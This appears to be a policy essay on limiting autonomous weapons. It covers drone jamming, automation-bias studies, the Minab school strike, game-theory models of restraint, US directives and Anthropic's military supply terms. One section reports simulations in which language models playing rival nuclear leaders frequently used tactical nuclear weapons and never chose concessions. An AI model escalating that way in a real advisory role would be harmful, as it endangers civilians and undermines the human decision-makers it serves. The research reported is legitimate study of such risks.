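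A rule could let a jammed drone finish an attack that a person had approved within, say, the last 30 seconds, and otherwise make it turn back or disarm itself. The time limit would matter because a tank that stood alone when the officer approved the attack might be parked beside a school a few minutes later. The enemy could still use jamming to block every attack that nobody had yet approved, and this vulnerability is one of the main military arguments for autonomy.

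### Control through a cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem by not using radio. Each drone unwinds a spool of thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video as light, which a radio jammer can't affect. The pilot also keeps a clear picture when the drone flies low behind trees or houses, where radio links often fail, and can call off the attack until the last moment. Russia and Ukraine both use such drones in large numbers.

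The cable's length limits how far the drone can fly, commonly to between 10 and 20 kilometres, although some models go farther. The spool's weight leaves less capacity for explosives or a larger battery. The fibre can also catch on a branch or snap, so, as with jamming, the army must decide in advance whether a disconnected drone should come down or carry on.

Fibre suits drones that pilots fly one at a time better than it suits a swarm. If 200 drones crossed paths over a valley, their cables would probably tangle. Even if they did not, the army would still need 34 operators to approve 200 attacks in a minute. Fibre-optic drones therefore weaken the argument that jamming forces armies to use autonomy, but mainly at short range and in small numbers.

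### Whether people check what software tells them

An operator with enough time and a good link may still approve whatever the software proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite good reason to trust it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised on five pictures of aircraft, then judged whether each of ten more belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

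Participants switched 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These rates include sensible switches as well as mistaken ones, because the advice was sometimes right.

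The participants were members of the public, and soldiers might behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first experiment. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's answer against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent.

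Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI caused the difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public, though they could not prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

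Training did not fix the opposite error of rejecting correct AI advice. Both groups did this in about 45 per cent of trials, perhaps because they distrusted the AI or were sure of their first answer. A commander whose operators rejected that many genuine targets would be tempted to stop asking for their approval.

The task probably made bad advice easier to resist than it would be in a real attack. Participants committed to an answer before they heard the AI's, whereas a drone operator will often see a vehicle that software has already marked as a tank. Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen the software identify 500 tanks correctly has little reason to look closely at the next vehicle it marks, and so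 may not notice if it is a bus.

Armed forces have made both kinds of error, trusting automation too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn recount two accidents in 2003 that involved Patriot air-defence missiles and killed three people. The system had misidentified friendly aircraft, and crews had followed a practice of leaving it on its automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

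### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. An internal Pentagon investigation counted 123 children killed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in all. No swarm or autonomous weapon took part, but the attack matters for rules on human approval because people were in charge of choosing the target and used AI to help them.

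The Pentagon has not released its findings, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Walls and separate entrances had since cut it off from the military site, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings years before the attack. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst noted some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The main database still listed the site as military.

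The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help plan its attacks. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners presumably prepared many of these in advance, so that rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school.

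AI's share of the blame is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that former officials also blamed outdated records that people had failed to correct, not AI. These accounts are compatible, because software can work as designed and still recommend a school that its database lists as a military base.

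Nothing made public so far suggests that AI ordered the Minab attack by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans made the final decisions on what to strike and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same post, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, the UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, which Washington denies.

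If Petraeus is right, requiring a human to approve every attack would not have saved the school. Whoever approved the attack would also have needed to know how old the information was, or have had time to look at a recent image. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point at a congressional hearing in September. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

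Greater speed and smaller staffs make such challenges less likely. Kahn and colleagues note that a US Army corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably did routine work that software now does better, but some might have noticed a sign of civilians, such as a playground, and raised a challenge.

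Hindustan Times reported that after the attack came to light, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such a tool might well have caught the mistake at Minab if it had access to the system that held the analyst's 2019 note. It could also give hurried staff another reason to assume that the target has already been checked.

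## What does a state lose if it limits autonomy and its adversary does not?

An army that has a person approve every attack will strike more slowly than an enemy that does not, and jamming may stop its drones before they reach their targets. Opponents of one-sided limits argue that such an army would lose soldiers, territory and perhaps the war, and that its restraint would make nobody safer, because the enemy's weapons would remain just as autonomous. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, made the argument briefly in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026): "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

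How strong this argument is depends on how much a state gains from being the only one without limits, and on how likely its adversary is to hold back too.

### A payoff table for two states

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to limit the autonomy of their weapons, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's score for each outcome, and B's scores mirror A's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

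| | B limits autonomy | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A limits autonomy | 3 | 0 |
| A does not | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Both countries do better if both limit autonomy (3) than if neither does (1), because they avoid an arms race and the accidents that come with it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that arms control assumes war is not a zero-sum game, so some outcomes are better for both sides. A country that limits autonomy alone gets 0. The score for a country that is alone in having no limits is disputed.

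If that score is 4, A does better without limits whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B accepts limits, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory problems for testing AI models, includes a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons, in which a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while the country's main rival makes the same choice.

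If the score is 2, A's best choice depends on B. When B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by breaking ranks. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate but can each catch only a hare alone. Let p be the probability that B holds back. A's average scores are then:

with limits: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

without limits: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Limits are the better choice for A when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means when p, the probability that B complies, is above 50 per cent. If A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to comply, limits score 1.8 and no limits 1.6. At 40 per cent, the scores are 1.2 and 1.4. A needs more confidence in B as the advantage of being the only side without limits grows. If that outcome scored 2.5, A would need to be more than 67 per cent sure that B would comply, and if it scored 3 or more, no level of confidence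 would be enough.

Two defence ministers could therefore accept the same logic and still disagree about limiting autonomy, because only one of them thinks that autonomy wins wars or that the enemy will cheat.

Seeing what the other side is doing helps even in the prisoner's dilemma, if the countries face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and A drops its own limits once it catches B cheating. B gains one point for each year that it cheats unnoticed (4 instead of 3) and loses two for each year after that (1 instead of 3). If A notices after a year, B is worse off by the end of the next. If A takes ten years, B stays ahead for almost another five, and a war might decide the contest before B's losses outweigh its gains.

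### How much terminal guidance helps

Most published figures on the military advantage of autonomy come from Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American drone companies. It reported that terminal guidance raised the share of drone attacks that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that units could often achieve their aim with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. At the midpoints of those ranges, 200 drones would score 150 hits with terminal guidance and 30 without it.

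The gain is smaller for highly skilled operators. The same study put their success rate at 30 to 50 per cent, so software would roughly double their hits. Some of the interviewees also sell the software. A "hit" meant only that the drone struck within a reasonable distance of its aiming point, so a drone could hit a tank but miss the spot where the armour is thin.

Newer evidence suggests that the technology works and is spreading, but doesn't provide a better estimate of its hit rate. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed technology cluster, tested terminal guidance from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry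 of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. That is a low bar, since a drone with an even chance of hitting on each attempt would pass half the time.

The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The increase may mostly reflect how many such drones the army now has. In 2024, when Ukraine was building nearly two million drones a year, the army began buying 10,000 with AI features. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies now make drones that use AI. One firm sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, so a poor army could afford it too.

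The drone does not need to choose its own target to achieve this gain, because the operator confirms the target first, according to CSIS. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, described current systems as having "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or steering towards it. A state could therefore ban weapons that select targets and keep all of the measured improvement, but it would fall much further behind if it also banned terminal guidance.

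A state can keep soldiers out of danger without autonomous weapons. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian casualties. The Decoder noted that in a similar operation in December 2024, people had steered the robots by remote control.

### What choosing targets would add

There is much less evidence about the extra advantage of letting weapons choose targets. That advantage should be greatest when jamming or the number of targets prevents an operator from choosing in time. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who supports a ban on such weapons, considers faster reactions probably the strongest military motive for them. He concedes that against an equally capable enemy, an army could lose its target or its own weapons because of seconds of radio delay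 and minutes of thought.

The defense of Taiwan is the strongest case for full autonomy. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs weapons that can complete a mission without human control, because jamming could cut off communication with them. It cites wargames in which the United States lost dozens of ships and ran out of long-range munitions within the first week. Cheap autonomous weapons could replace some of that firepower and operate close to the Chinese coast without risking crews. If this is right, the United States could help China win by limiting autonomy when China does not.

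The same study gives reasons to doubt that the advantage would be so large. It describes a blockade as China's most likely strategy, and predicts that the United States would avoid using fully autonomous weapons against a blockade for fear of escalation. Chinese guns, lasers and jammers would also make the weapons less effective, although the study argues that such defences make full autonomy more urgent. After a wargame called Aquatic Tiger, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, concluded that long-range autonomous underwater vehicles would be useful in large numbers but "not decisive", and that they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait.

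The only reported combat result is unimpressive. According to UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian drone developer Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that the ten drones in the unconfirmed 2024 attack hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. On CSIS's figures, ten drones with terminal guidance would have scored seven or eight hits. But the result comes from a single attack, and a drone that must search for a target may not find one. The software has presumably improved in the two years since.

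Any lead might also be short-lived. CSIS found that the two sides in Ukraine can copy each other's drone hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software much harder to copy. The Belfer Center warns that an American build-up could start an arms race that favours China, which has more industrial capacity and lower production costs. In the payoff table, the United States would then have given up a score of 3 for a score of 4 that lasts a year or two and a score of 1 from then on.

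### Errors and friendly fire

Autonomous weapons can also harm the army that uses them. An expert told UNN in 2026 (*Without GPS and constant communication*) that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might malfunction on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* repeats a story that a Ukrainian company's autonomous machine gun fired indiscriminately after its radio signals were jammed. The story came from an executive at another drone company, so it may be exaggerated.

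In Ukraine, both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that attacks anything it identifies as a T-72 tank could easily destroy a friendly one. An operator may know from the map that a friendly battalion has moved onto a road, but a drone that has been out of contact for half an hour may still be using the battalion's old position.

People misidentify targets too, and good software might do so less often. But a pilot who misidentifies a tank usually wastes one drone, while 200 drones running the same software can all make the same mistake. An enemy who discovered what causes the mistake could keep triggering it until the army noticed and updated the software.

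### Escalation before leaders can react

The most serious harm would be a war, or a larger war, that neither government wanted. Suppose two navies send armed drones to patrol a disputed strait, and both have programmed them to return fire within a second. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile launch and shoots. Within a minute, each side could lose dozens of drones and perhaps a ship with its crew, before either government knows what started the fighting. Analysts call this a "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions among the feared effects of military AI.

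*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which both people and autonomous systems made decisions. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, which suggests that a government might deliberately accept the risk of escalation to frighten its opponent. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, if a ship turns away slowly to show that it wants to avoid a fight, software that tracks only its range and weapons could miss the signal.

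RAND called the work exploratory. A single wargame can reveal a danger without showing how likely it is, and the systems in this one behaved according to its designers' assumptions.

A real danger of unintended escalation would change the payoff table. Suppose it lowers the score for two unrestrained countries from 1 to −1. A country facing an unrestrained rival would then do better to hold back and accept 0. But if being the only unrestrained country is still worth 4, each would want the other to hold back. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Fear of escalation can therefore encourage restraint, but it can also give an advantage to the government that seems most willing to risk disaster.

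### Crises run by language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also tested how AI models behave in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

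Payne's program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and disclosed the change only to that player. Two such accidents turned extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. In one game, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. It varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about a crisis or war, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They threatened nuclear use 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

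The results differ partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length. Payne's rates are still far higher, perhaps because the models faced an opponent that kept escalating, or because every game ended with a winner and a loser.

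Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of them. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who consulted such a model once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

Neither study shows what an AI agent would do in a real headquarters. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions for comparison, and their fixed options left out moves such as consulting an ally. Payne tied the deadlines to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two. Armed forces would give an agent their own instructions and data, and the models in both studies are older than the best ones of late 2026. The results apply more to agents that advise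 commanders than to the small image-recognition programs on drones, which do not weigh nuclear threats. The findings are still a reason for a government to keep an agent from escalating by itself, even if its adversary takes that risk.

### Holding back alone

A state that limits itself has little historical reason to expect its adversary to do the same. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations of the law of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare," though democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent had stopped. The study shows that states seldom hold back alone in war, but not that they lose when they do.

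Mutual restraint can also end by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre write that in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. With autonomous weapons, a government might have to decide whether to keep its own limits without knowing whether an attack came from a malfunction, a forbidden weapon or an enemy officer's decision.

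Ukraine is a partial counterexample to the claim that a state fighting for survival will drop its limits. UNITED24 Media reports that, more than four years into the full-scale invasion, the defence ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. Ukraine probably loses little by keeping these rules, because they allow terminal guidance. Kokhanovskyy's account, if true, suggests that the army has not always kept to such a limit.

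One-sided limits make the most sense when they would be worth having regardless of what the adversary does. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American think tanks, ran a wargame about a crisis in the South China Sea in which the United States and China both had large fleets of uncrewed vessels and aircraft. The experts concluded that Washington and its allies should adopt safety rules for these systems even if China refused to or cheated, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*.

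Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, gave three reasons. The United States would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway, so it would give up little. A public commitment would press Beijing to moderate its own behaviour. And predictable American vehicles would make accidents less likely even if the Chinese ones remained unpredictable, much as careful drivers have fewer crashes even when others on the road are reckless. But Shugart's rules were meant to prevent collisions and misunderstandings before a war. They don't show that an army at war could safely have a person approve each target while its enemy did not.

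A state could also develop and test target-selecting software but load it onto its drones only if an adversary used such weapons first. This would shorten the time the state was at a disadvantage, perhaps to a few weeks, and give the adversary a reason not to start. But it would also make the state's promise to limit autonomy harder to believe because, as Altmann points out, an army could install the forbidden software soon after an inspector left.

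### Automatic defence against incoming drones

A state might reduce the risk by limiting autonomy in attack but not in defence. A person would have to approve every attack on soldiers, vehicles or buildings, but guns and interceptor drones could automatically shoot down anything flying at the state's troops. Altmann's proposed ban exempts close-in defences such as the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships that can fire at incoming missiles without human input.

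The case for human approval is weaker in defence. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which gives an operator time to approve perhaps one shot. If 20 drones arrive together, most will get through. The drones also have nobody on board, and the defender can warn friendly pilots to stay out of the area the weapon covers.

Good defences would raise the payoff table's score for holding back alone and lower the score for an unrestrained attacker. If the first rose from 0 to 0.5 and the second fell from 2 to 1.5, A would need to be only 25 per cent confident that B would comply, instead of 50 per cent. If the attacker's score had been 4, defences that brought it below 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and restraint could make sense for a country that trusted its rival enough.

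Ukraine's interceptor drones suggest that such defences are feasible. UNITED24 Media reports, without giving a source, that they succeed up to 95 per cent of the time with AI assistance and account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. If a defender sent one interceptor against each of 200 attack drones and 95 per cent succeeded, ten would get through. A second interceptor for each would probably stop all or nearly all of them, if there was time. Under the ministry's rules, a person must still verify the target in the final stages of an interception, so Ukraine's results are better evidence for using AI in air defence than for removing the person.

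Automatic defences can also kill the wrong people, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed. The exception would be safest if it covered only uncrewed aircraft and missiles approaching a defined place. South Korea's sentry guns on the border with North Korea are also defensive, but they target people, so an exception for all "defensive" weapons would allow the kind of weapon that humanitarian groups most want to ban.

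It would also be hard to keep the exception narrow, because somebody could add lorries to an interceptor's target list. Commanders might argue that the best defence is to strike the drone crews several kilometres behind the front. A lorry with automatic guns could also protect an invading column from the defender's drones. Lamberth and Scharre list anti-ballistic missile systems among the weapons that states have considered destabilising, because they can provoke an arms race or tempt a government to strike first. A country with much better drone defences than its neighbour might likewise feel safer attacking.

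## Do limits that militaries and AI companies set for themselves hold?

Some governments and companies have set their own limits on military autonomy, without a treaty. Two of the best documented are the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the terms on which the AI company Anthropic supplied its models to the US military. Such limits are quick to adopt but easy to abandon. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and a company that restricts what its customers do may lose them. In 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions.

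### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, told reporters that it also does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

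The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it leaves unclear what level of judgment is enough and who decides. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the vagueness is deliberate and cites a 2016 US statement that the right level depends on where the weapon operates. This is reasonable, because a single decision to launch might be enough against warships on an empty sea but far too little in a town. However, it is hard to show that anyone has broken such a rule.

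Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Tests must give confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions off. If an officer sent 200 drones to search a wooded slope for 20 minutes, the drones would have to stop or ask for instructions when the time was up. These requirements resemble the limits discussed in Geneva, which also let the commander choose how long the attack may last and how large an area it may cover.

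Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must also approve new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces can use them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the officials look at test results, training, a completed legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does something unintended.

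A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected surroundings change substantially. Loading a description of people into a drone approved for hunting tanks would therefore probably require two more approvals. The directive relies on the armed forces to report these changes themselves.

### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. As in the CCW group's definition, a particular tank formation counts as a group, but a type of tank does not.

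In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. If it may, the distinction weakens, because a weapon that skipped the review would do much the same job as one that needed it.

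The directive also exempts some defensive weapons that a person supervises, such as guns that protect bases, crewed ships or deployed drones. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, so a sentry gun that fires at people would still need the review. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Software that drafts a plan of attack for an officer may therefore fall outside it, and Tan finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit.

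In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, describe the weapon, give the reason and say how long the waiver should last. Congress can then object, but the weapon may already have been in use for a month. Some details can go into a classified annex, so the public might never learn which weapon it was.

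### Whether officials follow the guidelines

The directive tells weapon developers to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how well developers follow them. It surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. Some of the projects identify targets, and others process surveillance or support decisions.

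Four of the ten project teams said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, as the guidelines encourage. Most had taken at least initial steps to comply, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common the problem is among 300.

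The GAO's findings on staffing are more worrying because they affect every project. In 2023, the office that helps teach the guidelines received permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the other posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the guidelines come from a 2021 memo and lack the force of a formal instruction. Directive 3000.09 is binding inside the Pentagon, so the survey does not show that officials ignore it too. But the directive's reviews also depend on people with time and expertise to examine each system.

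### The April 2026 targeting manual

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the manual that explains how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the manual, but Bloomberg obtained access to it. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the manual says humans currently initiate actions and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop.

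The manual goes further, saying that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". As in the stag hunt, US restraint would then depend on what other countries do, or what American officials believe those countries are doing.

These passages come from a chapter on the future and do not authorise any weapon. The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and says that AI-assisted decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

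That reply describes a practice the directive does not require. The Pentagon could therefore take the human out of the loop without changing the directive, as long as each new weapon passed the required reviews or received a waiver. Tan found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not.

### Trump's order to rewrite the directive

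On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and cancels President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject. It gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires him to review it every year.

The memorandum gives little detail about the new version of the directive. The new version should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy that military AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A swarm of 200 drones that chose their own targets would meet that definition if an officer could watch them and call them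 back. The new directive could therefore keep a person on the loop and still comply. It is less clear whether the swarm would meet the definition if the officer's radio link failed.

No new version of the Pentagon's 2023 directive had appeared publicly by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 version presumably still applies, unless the Pentagon has quietly replaced it, as it did with the targeting manual.

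### The Senate's draft rules

Congress could make the directive harder to abandon by turning it into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write much of it into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions, which largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

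The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives more detail about what it involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record its target selection, including the data and logic behind it. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the 200 drones attacked a bus, investigators could then examine the system's records as well as the officer's recollection.

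The draft also flatly prohibits using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that prohibition in a separate bill. A program could still recommend which bases to destroy, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Its rules rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. A legal duty to test weapons realistically would achieve little if the office lacked the staff to do it.

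Congress had not settled the final defence bill by early December, so it was still unclear whether the autonomy rules would survive. Support for including the planned Autonomous Warfare Command in the bill also looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth can delegate existing powers, according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

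### How Ukraine's and Britain's rules compare

Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous operation is much stricter than the American directive, although the unconfirmed attack near Chasiv Yar suggests that Ukrainian forces may not always have kept to such a limit. Britain's old declaration that it planned no autonomous weapons constrained British forces very little, because its narrow definition covered almost nothing they might have wanted to buy. The American directive defines such weapons much more broadly but permits them after a review.

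### The restrictions that Anthropic would not drop

AI companies can also set limits through their terms of supply. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

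Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed the restrictions on Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the company could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to keep them.

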